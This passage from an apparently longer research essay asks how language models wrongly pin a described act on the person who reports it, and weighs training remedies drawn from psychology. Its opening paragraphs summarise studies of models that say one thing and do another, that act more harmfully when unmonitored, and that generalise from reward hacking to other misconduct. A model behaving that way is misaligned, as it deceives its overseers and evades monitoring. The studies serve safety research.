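Kutasov and colleagues also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. A model can therefore attribute a value to Claude without fully adopting it, even when the model is supposed to be Claude.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a larger gap between what a model says and what it does. They trained a model on documents about shipping dispatchers who followed a charter of fairness rules instead of maximizing profit. They then gave it 8,192 practice decisions in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When they changed 2 percent of the practice decisions to favor profit, the model followed the charter only 13 percent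 of the time, though in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

Documents can also change a model's behavior by changing what it believes about its situation. In *Propensities Please* (2026), a model already trained to have a harmful tendency was given documents that taught it particular facts. Its rate of harmful actions when unmonitored rose from 9 to 33 percent, but unrelated tests showed no general increase in bad behavior. The researchers attribute most of the rise to those facts and at most a minority to a change in the model's tendencies.

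Even extensive description sometimes fails to change how a model generalizes. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model still generalized from reward hacking to other kinds of misconduct, a pattern known as emergent misalignment.

Training on text about villains did not reliably produce harmful assistants. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions with human-written web pages, many of them about villains and domination. At most 4.58 percent of the models' later answers were harmful but coherent, and in that case about a third of all answers were incoherent. When the training data instead consisted of new questions and answers that a model wrote, inspired by the same pages, the rate reached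 10.42 percent with much less incoherence. The effect apparently depends not only on the subject of the text but also on the form of an assistant's answer, or on something about machine-written text.

### What an associative account predicts

The assistant told as many stories about bees as about crows but did not talk about them equally often, so it did not simply take on whatever behavior appeared in its stories. Co-occurrence alone also fits poorly with the experiment by Hu and colleagues. Their two sets of documents mentioned reward hacking about equally often, but training on one generally increased it and training on the other generally reduced it. Co-occurrence may explain a smaller result, since both sets made their largest model reason more about maximizing reward.

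A richer associative account can explain the affinity effect. MATIT, the network that imitates transference in people, has a separate node for each person, so it cannot represent resemblance. Suppose it had nodes for "helpful", "dismissive" and "human" instead, and learned by the same rule that helpful humans talk about bees and dismissive humans about crows. Starting from zero, its links would approach these values:

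| Feature | Link to bees | Link to crows |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Dismissive | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| Human | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A helpful human activates "bees" at 0.67 + 0.33 = 1 and "crows" at −0.33 + 0.33 = 0, as in the stories. A helpful assistant that is not human activates them at 0.67 and −0.33, so "bees" still scores higher. Making the assistant dismissive swaps the two numbers. The network reproduces the affinity effect and its reversal without judging anyone, although some process must first infer from the text who is helpful.

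*Story Imprinting* offers a similar explanation. If a conversation puts the model in an internal state close to the one it had at the same point in the stories, it tends to continue in the same way. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found comparable evidence in models trained directly on bad answers. The closer the original model's activations for a new question were to its activations for the training questions, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data.

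*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a competing explanation, in which a model learns to simulate many characters from its initial training data and later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. *Story Imprinting* argues that its results complicate this view, because stories about humans do not directly describe the assistant's character. The model is also unlikely to have already learned a character who starts talking about bees when told not to do something. The two explanations may still be compatible, since the characters a model has already learned could determine which people in the stories it treats as similar to the assistant.

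Resemblance seems to matter less in human transference. People linked superstition to a banana, and transference did not noticeably weaken when communicators differed in gender from the person they described. But gender is only one kind of resemblance, and those experiments measured observers' beliefs, not communicators' later behavior.

An experiment closer to transference would train a model on stories in which a helpful character either commits sabotage or only reports someone else's sabotage. If the assistant became harmful after training on the reporting stories, it would have taken on the trait from a character who only described it. Researchers could then show the same model a new report by a human witness and ask how trustworthy the witness seems. This would test whether a model that takes on a described trait also attributes it to the person describing it.

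## What reduces transference in people, and what that suggests for training

Orghian summarizes a 1998 account by Skowronski and Carlston in which transference takes three steps. A listener infers a trait from the description and links it to the wrong person, and the link later affects how the listener judges that person. Experimenters have tried to interrupt each step, with very different results.

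A good remedy should also reduce transference without stopping people from drawing the ordinary inference about the actor. If Mary's colleague stopped listening, the colleague would not transfer the trait to Mary, but would learn nothing about Adam either.

### Showing the actor

In most transference experiments, participants see a photograph of only the communicator. In a 2007 study, Matthew Crawford, Skowronski and Chris Stiff added a photograph of the actor. According to Orghian, the relearning test then showed a link between the trait and the actor, but none between the trait and the communicator.

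Goren and Todorov also found no transference in three experiments that showed a relevant and an irrelevant person together. They concluded that a trait attaches to an irrelevant person only when the relevant one is absent.

In an earlier paper, *The person reference process in spontaneous trait inferences*, Todorov and Uleman (2004) also showed two faces at once, but some link to the irrelevant person remained in all five studies. The trait was linked more strongly to the actor, and this difference held with 120 faces, after a week's delay, when the faces were turned at a different angle in the test, and when participants paid equal attention to both faces.

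Goren and Todorov also used false recognition, so the type of test can't explain the disagreement. Sample size might, because a weakened effect can easily go undetected in a small study. Showing the actor's face clearly weakens transference, but the evidence is mixed on whether it eliminates the effect.

It is also unclear why the face helps. One possibility, assumed in Orghian's network model, is that it draws attention away from the communicator. In *Seeing, but not thinking*, Crawford, Skowronski and colleagues (2008) tested this in two studies with three measures of visual attention and concluded that attention to the actor's photograph did not explain the result. They think the photograph prompts people to make an inference about the actor, much as they would about someone describing themselves, and that this keeps the trait from attaching to the communicator.

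Measuring where people look can miss what they are thinking about, so the dispute is not settled. An experimenter could test the two explanations by showing the communicator beside a stranger who has nothing to do with the description. If distraction is enough to weaken transference, the stranger's face should weaken it too. If listeners need someone to attribute the trait to, only the actor's face should weaken it.

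### Separating the face from the description

In Goren and Todorov's third experiment, as Orghian describes it, participants first saw a face without learning the person's role. After the face disappeared, they read about the behavior and learned whether it had anything to do with that person. With this change in timing, transference disappeared, but participants still made inferences about actors.

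Learning the role late is probably not the reason, because transference still occurred in other experiments that revealed the role at the end. The gap between seeing the face and reading about the behavior seems to matter more. Orghian suggests that people store a face and a trait in the same memory trace when they encounter them together, so that each later cues the other. A face that disappears before people read about the behavior is less likely to become part of that trace. Readers have a reason to think back to the face of the person who acted, but not to the face of a bystander.

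Ramos and colleagues offer a related explanation for their finding that names without faces produced no transference. They suggest that a link might last only if its strength passes a threshold, and that visual prominence and relevance to the behavior both add to that strength. An actor is relevant even when out of sight, but a communicator's link depends mostly on prominence. Under this account, a modest reduction in prominence could eliminate transference.

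Labeling the face as irrelevant was less effective. Goren and Todorov printed some sentences in red to show that they were unrelated to the face beside them, but transference persisted.

### Asking who did what

The simplest remedy that worked was a question Carlston and Skowronski used in 2005. Just before each rating, participants circled "self" or "other" to indicate whose behavior the person had described. Transference disappeared, but the effect for people who had described their own behavior grew, so the question did not just make participants reluctant to judge anybody.

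The result is puzzling because participants often remembered the roles incorrectly. Those who wrongly circled "self" for a communicator had a reason to attribute the trait to that person, so some of the effect should have remained. Perhaps there were too few such mistakes to affect the averages, or the question made participants cautious about everyone they marked "other".

The question also came after participants had studied the material, so it may have only kept the link from affecting the ratings, without changing the link in memory. Such links are durable. Orghian cites experiments from 1994 and 1995 in which they persisted even when participants could neither recognize nor recall the behavior. A relearning test given after the question would show whether the link was still there.

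In 1998 and 2005, experimenters told participants about transference and asked them to avoid it, but it still occurred. Warnings also fail to prevent ordinary trait inference. Orghian describes a related 1984 experiment in which people drew conclusions about someone's character even though they knew that circumstances had caused the behavior.

People who are warned about transference have to correct for an influence they can't observe. Mary's colleague doesn't know how much of a cool feeling towards Mary comes from the remark about Adam, so can't tell how much to discount. The question "Did Mary describe herself or someone else?" is easier to deal with because it has a definite answer.

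Giving participants extra time with each item did not noticeably weaken transference either. But Orghian reports the extra time as 20 milliseconds, which is too short to help and presumably a misprint, so it's hard to say how strong a test this was.

### Mental load

The results on mental load seem to conflict. Orghian cites the 2007 study by Crawford, Skowronski and Stiff as evidence that transference occurs under load. But Wells and colleagues found that load weakened both transference and ordinary inference, measured by both relearning and ratings. They found similar results when they compared people who already differed in mental capacity.

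These findings are compatible, because load could reduce transference and still leave an effect large enough to detect.

*The efficiency of binding spontaneous trait inferences to actors' faces* (Todorov and Uleman, 2003) tested whether linking a trait to an actor depends little on attention. Participants formed the links even when they saw each face and sentence for only two seconds, and also when they processed the material superficially. This is consistent with Wells and colleagues' result, because a link can form under poor conditions and still be weaker than usual.

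Cognitive load may reduce transference mainly by disrupting an early step, when readers infer the trait from the behavior. It could in principle also strengthen transference, by preventing people from correcting a first impression. Orghian describes an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues in which participants watched a video of an anxious-looking woman discussing either relaxing or stressful topics. Participants took the topic into account when they rated how anxious she was, unless they were under heavy load. If listeners routinely corrected their impressions of communicators in this way, load should have increased transference. Wells and colleagues found that load reduced it, so either listeners rarely make this correction or losing it has less effect than the disruption of earlier steps.

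Load is therefore a poor remedy. It probably weakens transference by making people worse at understanding what they read, and they lose part of their impression of the actor too.

### Counterparts in language models

Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies on transference in a language model, but experiments on related errors give some guidance. In the table, "indirect" means researchers tested something similar on a different error.

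| Intervention in people | Result in people | Counterpart for a model | Evidence in models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the actor's face too | Transference weaker or absent, inference intact | Name the actor in training text | Untested |
| Remove the face before the description | Transference absent, inference intact | Move the byline away from the story | Untested |
| Mark the face as irrelevant | Transference weaker than inference, but present | Label each document's author and type | Untested |
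| Ask who did what before each rating | Transference absent | State who did what before judging | Indirect, fewer errors |
| Warn people about the effect | Transference still present | Instruct the model to avoid it | Indirect, somewhat fewer errors |
| Reduce mental capacity | Both effects weaker | Give the model longer, more crowded prompts | Indirect, probably more errors |
| None | None | Train on examples with the roles swapped | Indirect, models can learn roles from balanced text |

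Comparing a crowded prompt to mental load in people can be misleading. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger found that long lists and filler text weakened the signals a model uses to tell people apart. A model given such a prompt may still infer the trait well but assign it to the wrong person.

Repetition is another reason for caution. Participants in these experiments usually saw a description only once or a few times, whereas a model may train on hundreds of articles with the same byline. Suppose that each article closes 1 percent of the remaining gap between a name's current association with crime and the strongest association it can reach:

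association after n articles = 1 − (1 − 0.01)^n

A remedy that halves the rate of learning to 0.5 percent per article also halves the association after one article, from 0.010 to 0.005. After 400 articles, however, the associations are 0.98 without the remedy and 0.87 with it. (These rates are invented, and real training is much less regular.) To have a lasting effect, an intervention has to change what the model eventually learns, because one that only slows the learning could look impressive after a single exposure but achieve little over a career of court reporting.

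### Naming the actor

The actor's name is the nearest equivalent in text to a second photograph. The names experiment by Ramos and colleagues offers a hint that naming the actor might reduce transference, but it also left out the faces, so it can't separate the effects of the two changes.

German court reports often omit the defendant's name, but a developer could insert an invented one before training. Restoring the real name would be a bad idea, since newspapers withhold it to protect people. The invented names would also have to vary, or the model would learn to associate one name with many unrelated crimes.

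A second name could affect the model through its attention mechanism, which resembles Orghian's network in one respect. Most current language models are transformers, whose attention units spread a total weight of one over the tokens in the text so far:

weight on token i = exp(score of i) / (sum of exp(score) over all tokens so far)

Suppose an attention head gives the reporter's name a score of 1 when the model processes "convicted", and the other tokens contribute 5 to the sum of exponentiated scores. The name then receives 2.72 / 7.72, or 35 percent, of the attention weight. Adding a defendant with a score of 2 increases the sum by 7.39, which lowers the reporter's share to 18 percent. But a large model has many attention heads, and some could still connect the reporter to the crime.

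Naming the defendant also leaves the byline in the same text as the words about the crime, but it gives the model a better candidate for the person who "was convicted". That may be enough if the error comes from a missing candidate rather than from the association between the byline and the crime.

Researchers could test this by extending the training experiment described earlier, which uses invented reporters. They would train one copy of the model on articles that name the defendants and another on articles that do not. If the first copy makes far fewer false accusations, the missing names cause much of the problem.

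Another option is to turn the byline into a sentence, such as "Weber covered this trial for the newspaper." Bogdan and Lindsey found that most models distinguished two people almost perfectly when each fact had its own sentence, though they tested how models read a prompt, not what models retain from training. The added sentence would also make the reporter the subject of a statement, which a reporter's articles usually don't do.

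### Swapping the roles

A developer could also write training examples in which the same two people exchange roles:

- Weber reported that Klein had committed fraud.
- Klein reported that Weber had committed fraud.
- Klein committed the fraud that Weber reported.
- Weber committed the fraud that Klein reported.

Each name appears with "fraud" in all four sentences and is the offender's name in two of them. The offender is named first in two sentences and second in the other two. A model that relies on co-occurrence or word order will therefore correctly identify who committed the fraud only half the time, and it has to use the grammar to do better.

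Ordinary text gives a model less reason to learn this. In the earlier invented example, 95 of every 100 names strongly associated with "convicted" belonged to offenders. A model that gave every such name a 95 percent chance of being an offender would have an average prediction error of

−0.95 × ln(0.95) − 0.05 × ln(0.05) ≈ 0.20

With the swapped sentences, a model that can't tell the roles apart does best by giving each person a 50 percent chance, for an error of −ln(0.5) ≈ 0.69. Learning the roles can bring the error close to zero with or without the swapped sentences, so the possible improvement is more than three times as large with them. Training rewards improvements in proportion to their size, and this one would no longer depend on a few unusual cases.

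None of the human experiments trained people in this way. The closest evidence from models comes from *Story Imprinting*, in which equal numbers of stories had characters talking about bees and crows. The models learned which kind of character talked about which animal, so they can learn more than co-occurrence when the training data are balanced.

The method is limited with real people, because swapping the roles of a court reporter and a defendant would mean writing false accusations against the reporter and training the model on them. Invented names avoid this, but then the training teaches the model to read roles in general and nothing about that reporter. Kang and Choi's attempt to reduce reliance on co-occurrence did not improve recall of rare facts that were missing from the training, which is a reason to doubt that training on invented people would repair an association already stored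 for a real one. Such training seems more likely to help when the article is in the model's prompt.

The examples should also include people who report their own misconduct. Otherwise, the model could wrongly learn that anyone who reports a fraud must be innocent.

### Labeling each document's source

Developers could begin each training document with a label giving its type, author and subject, such as "Court report. Written by Weber. Subject: the trial of another person." Unlike Thorne's proposal to remove Bernklau's name from his articles, this would preserve the evidence that he is a journalist.

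A label could weaken the name's association with crime by offering a better explanation for the crime words. The delta rule from Orghian's network shows how. Suppose that a simple network learns from crime reports by ten reporters, with every active node set to 1. Without labels, the byline is the only available cue, so each reporter's link to crime approaches 1. Now add a "court report" node that is active for all ten. Starting from zero, the links approach

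label's link = 10 / 11 ≈ 0.91

each reporter's link = 1 / 11 ≈ 0.09

The two still add up to 1 when the network processes a report, so its predictions are as good as before. But when somebody asks about Weber without mentioning court reports, the name alone activates crime at only 0.09. This remedy changes the value that the link approaches, however many articles Weber writes, instead of just slowing learning.

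A language model already has many cues to a document's type, including its headline and legal vocabulary, so it may do some of this without a label. Adding one could therefore help much less than in the example. A label might also fail to prevent transference, since participants in Goren and Todorov formed links even when a sentence's red color clearly signaled that the face was irrelevant.

Separating the face from the behavior worked better in people, and a developer could imitate this by moving the byline to the end. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so moving the byline from the top to the bottom would train the model to predict the name from the crime instead of the crime from the name. This should weaken the association that matters when a user asks "Who is Weber?", because that question starts from the name. It might also make the model more likely to mention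 Weber when someone asks for criminals in Tübingen.

Labels would be hard to produce at scale. Software would have to work out who wrote billions of pages, many of which have no byline or name several people, and a wrong label would put the error it was meant to prevent directly into the training data. Users also don't label their questions, so developers would need to leave some documents unlabeled for the model to practice on.

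An experiment comparing the effects of labeled and unlabeled court reports is still feasible. Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch to study the effects of documents about AI systems, and researchers could use models of that size for the court reports.

### Stating who did what before answering

The question that eliminated transference in people is easy to adapt for a language model. Before the model rates Paul or summarizes an article about him, it writes down who did what, for example "Isaac speaks three languages, and Paul mentioned it." It then answers with this sentence in its context.

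Two related studies are encouraging, although neither measured whether models transferred a trait to the person describing it. In a study of counterspeech, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues removed most of GPT-4's false alarms about hate speech by prompting it to decide first whether a text used hateful language or only mentioned it, though the prompt also added definitions and examples. Step-by-step reasoning had a smaller benefit in experiments on illusory correlation by Mai, Shao and colleagues.

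The participants in 2005 had to remember the roles and often got them wrong, but a model can check them if the article is in the prompt. In *Legible Failures*, however, models sometimes encoded the right answer internally and still gave a wrong one, so a model could still write down the wrong role.

Such a mistake might do more harm than the transference it was supposed to prevent. In an invented example, a model normally rates every communicator 0.3 points too dishonest. With the extra step, it correctly identifies 95 percent of them and rates those fairly, but mistakes the other 5 percent for the offender and rates them 2 points too dishonest. The average error falls from 0.3 to 0.1 points, but one communicator in 20 is now rated much more unfairly than before, so an evaluation should report the worst errors as well as the average.

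The step is much less useful when the error comes from the model's weights. If someone enters only a reporter's name and the model does not search the web, it has no article to check. It would have to reconstruct the reporter's role from the same training that created the false association, and it might state as fact that the reporter was the defendant. Here the model should search first or say that it does not know.

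Even a correct statement could leave the stored association intact, as may have happened with the participants who circled "other". The accusation could then return in any answer where the model skips the step. Developers could train the model to take the step routinely, but they would need to test its answers, not just its explanations. Baines, Bostock and colleagues found that a model could keep endorsing a set of rules in conversation after it had largely stopped following them.

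### Telling the model to avoid the error

An instruction such as "Do not attribute an act to the person who reports it" is easy to add, but the human results suggest it would fail. Models may respond better than people, though. In the counterspeech study, a definition and an instruction, without worked examples, removed roughly a third of the false alarms.

Developers train models to follow instructions, and the instruction stays in the context while the model writes its answer, whereas a participant has to remember a warning and work out how to apply it to a feeling. But an instruction can help only if the model correctly identifies the reporter. If it mistakes Weber for the defendant, it can follow the instruction and still accuse him.

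The wording of the instruction probably matters too. "Avoid unfair impressions" resembles the warnings that didn't reduce transference in people, because it doesn't specify what to check. "Identify the author of the article before you describe anyone's conduct" is closer to the question about "self" and "other". An experimenter could test identical articles with each instruction and with none.

### Keeping the justified inferences

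Training a model never to infer anything about a person from what that person describes would eliminate transference, but it would also prevent reasonable inferences, such as that someone who files weekly reports from a courthouse is probably a journalist.

How much a remark should change an impression depends on how the speaker came to make it:

odds after the remark = odds before it × P(remark | speaker has the trait) / P(remark | speaker lacks it)

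As an invented example, suppose that 20 percent of people are apathetic about politics, so the odds that Mary is apathetic are 0.25. If she mentions a friend who never votes, and apathetic people are 1.5 times as likely as others to do so, the odds rise to 0.375, or a probability of about 27 percent. If a computer assigned her the remark, apathetic people were no more likely than others to make it, so the probability should stay at 20 percent. Transference is any increase in the model's estimate beyond the justified change.

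Pairs of training examples could teach a model to consider whether a speaker chose a remark. Both examples in a pair would contain the same remark, but the speaker would choose it in one and be assigned it at random in the other. The desired answer would allow a small change in the model's judgment of the speaker in the first case and none in the second. Other pairs could vary the speaker's tone.

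The right answer is harder to determine when the speaker did choose the remark. A model trained on human ratings could learn the error along with the reasonable inference, because people show transference themselves. Speakers' answers to a questionnaire about their own traits would be a better standard. Researchers could use those answers to estimate how much a chosen remark reveals about the speaker, and then penalize the model for inferring more than that.

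Any test of a remedy should include both versions of each remark, one assigned to the speaker and one the speaker chose to make. If training stops assigned remarks from changing how the model judges the speaker, but leaves a justified change for chosen remarks, the model has learned to consider why the speaker said something. If both changes disappear, it may only have learned to say nothing about speakers.
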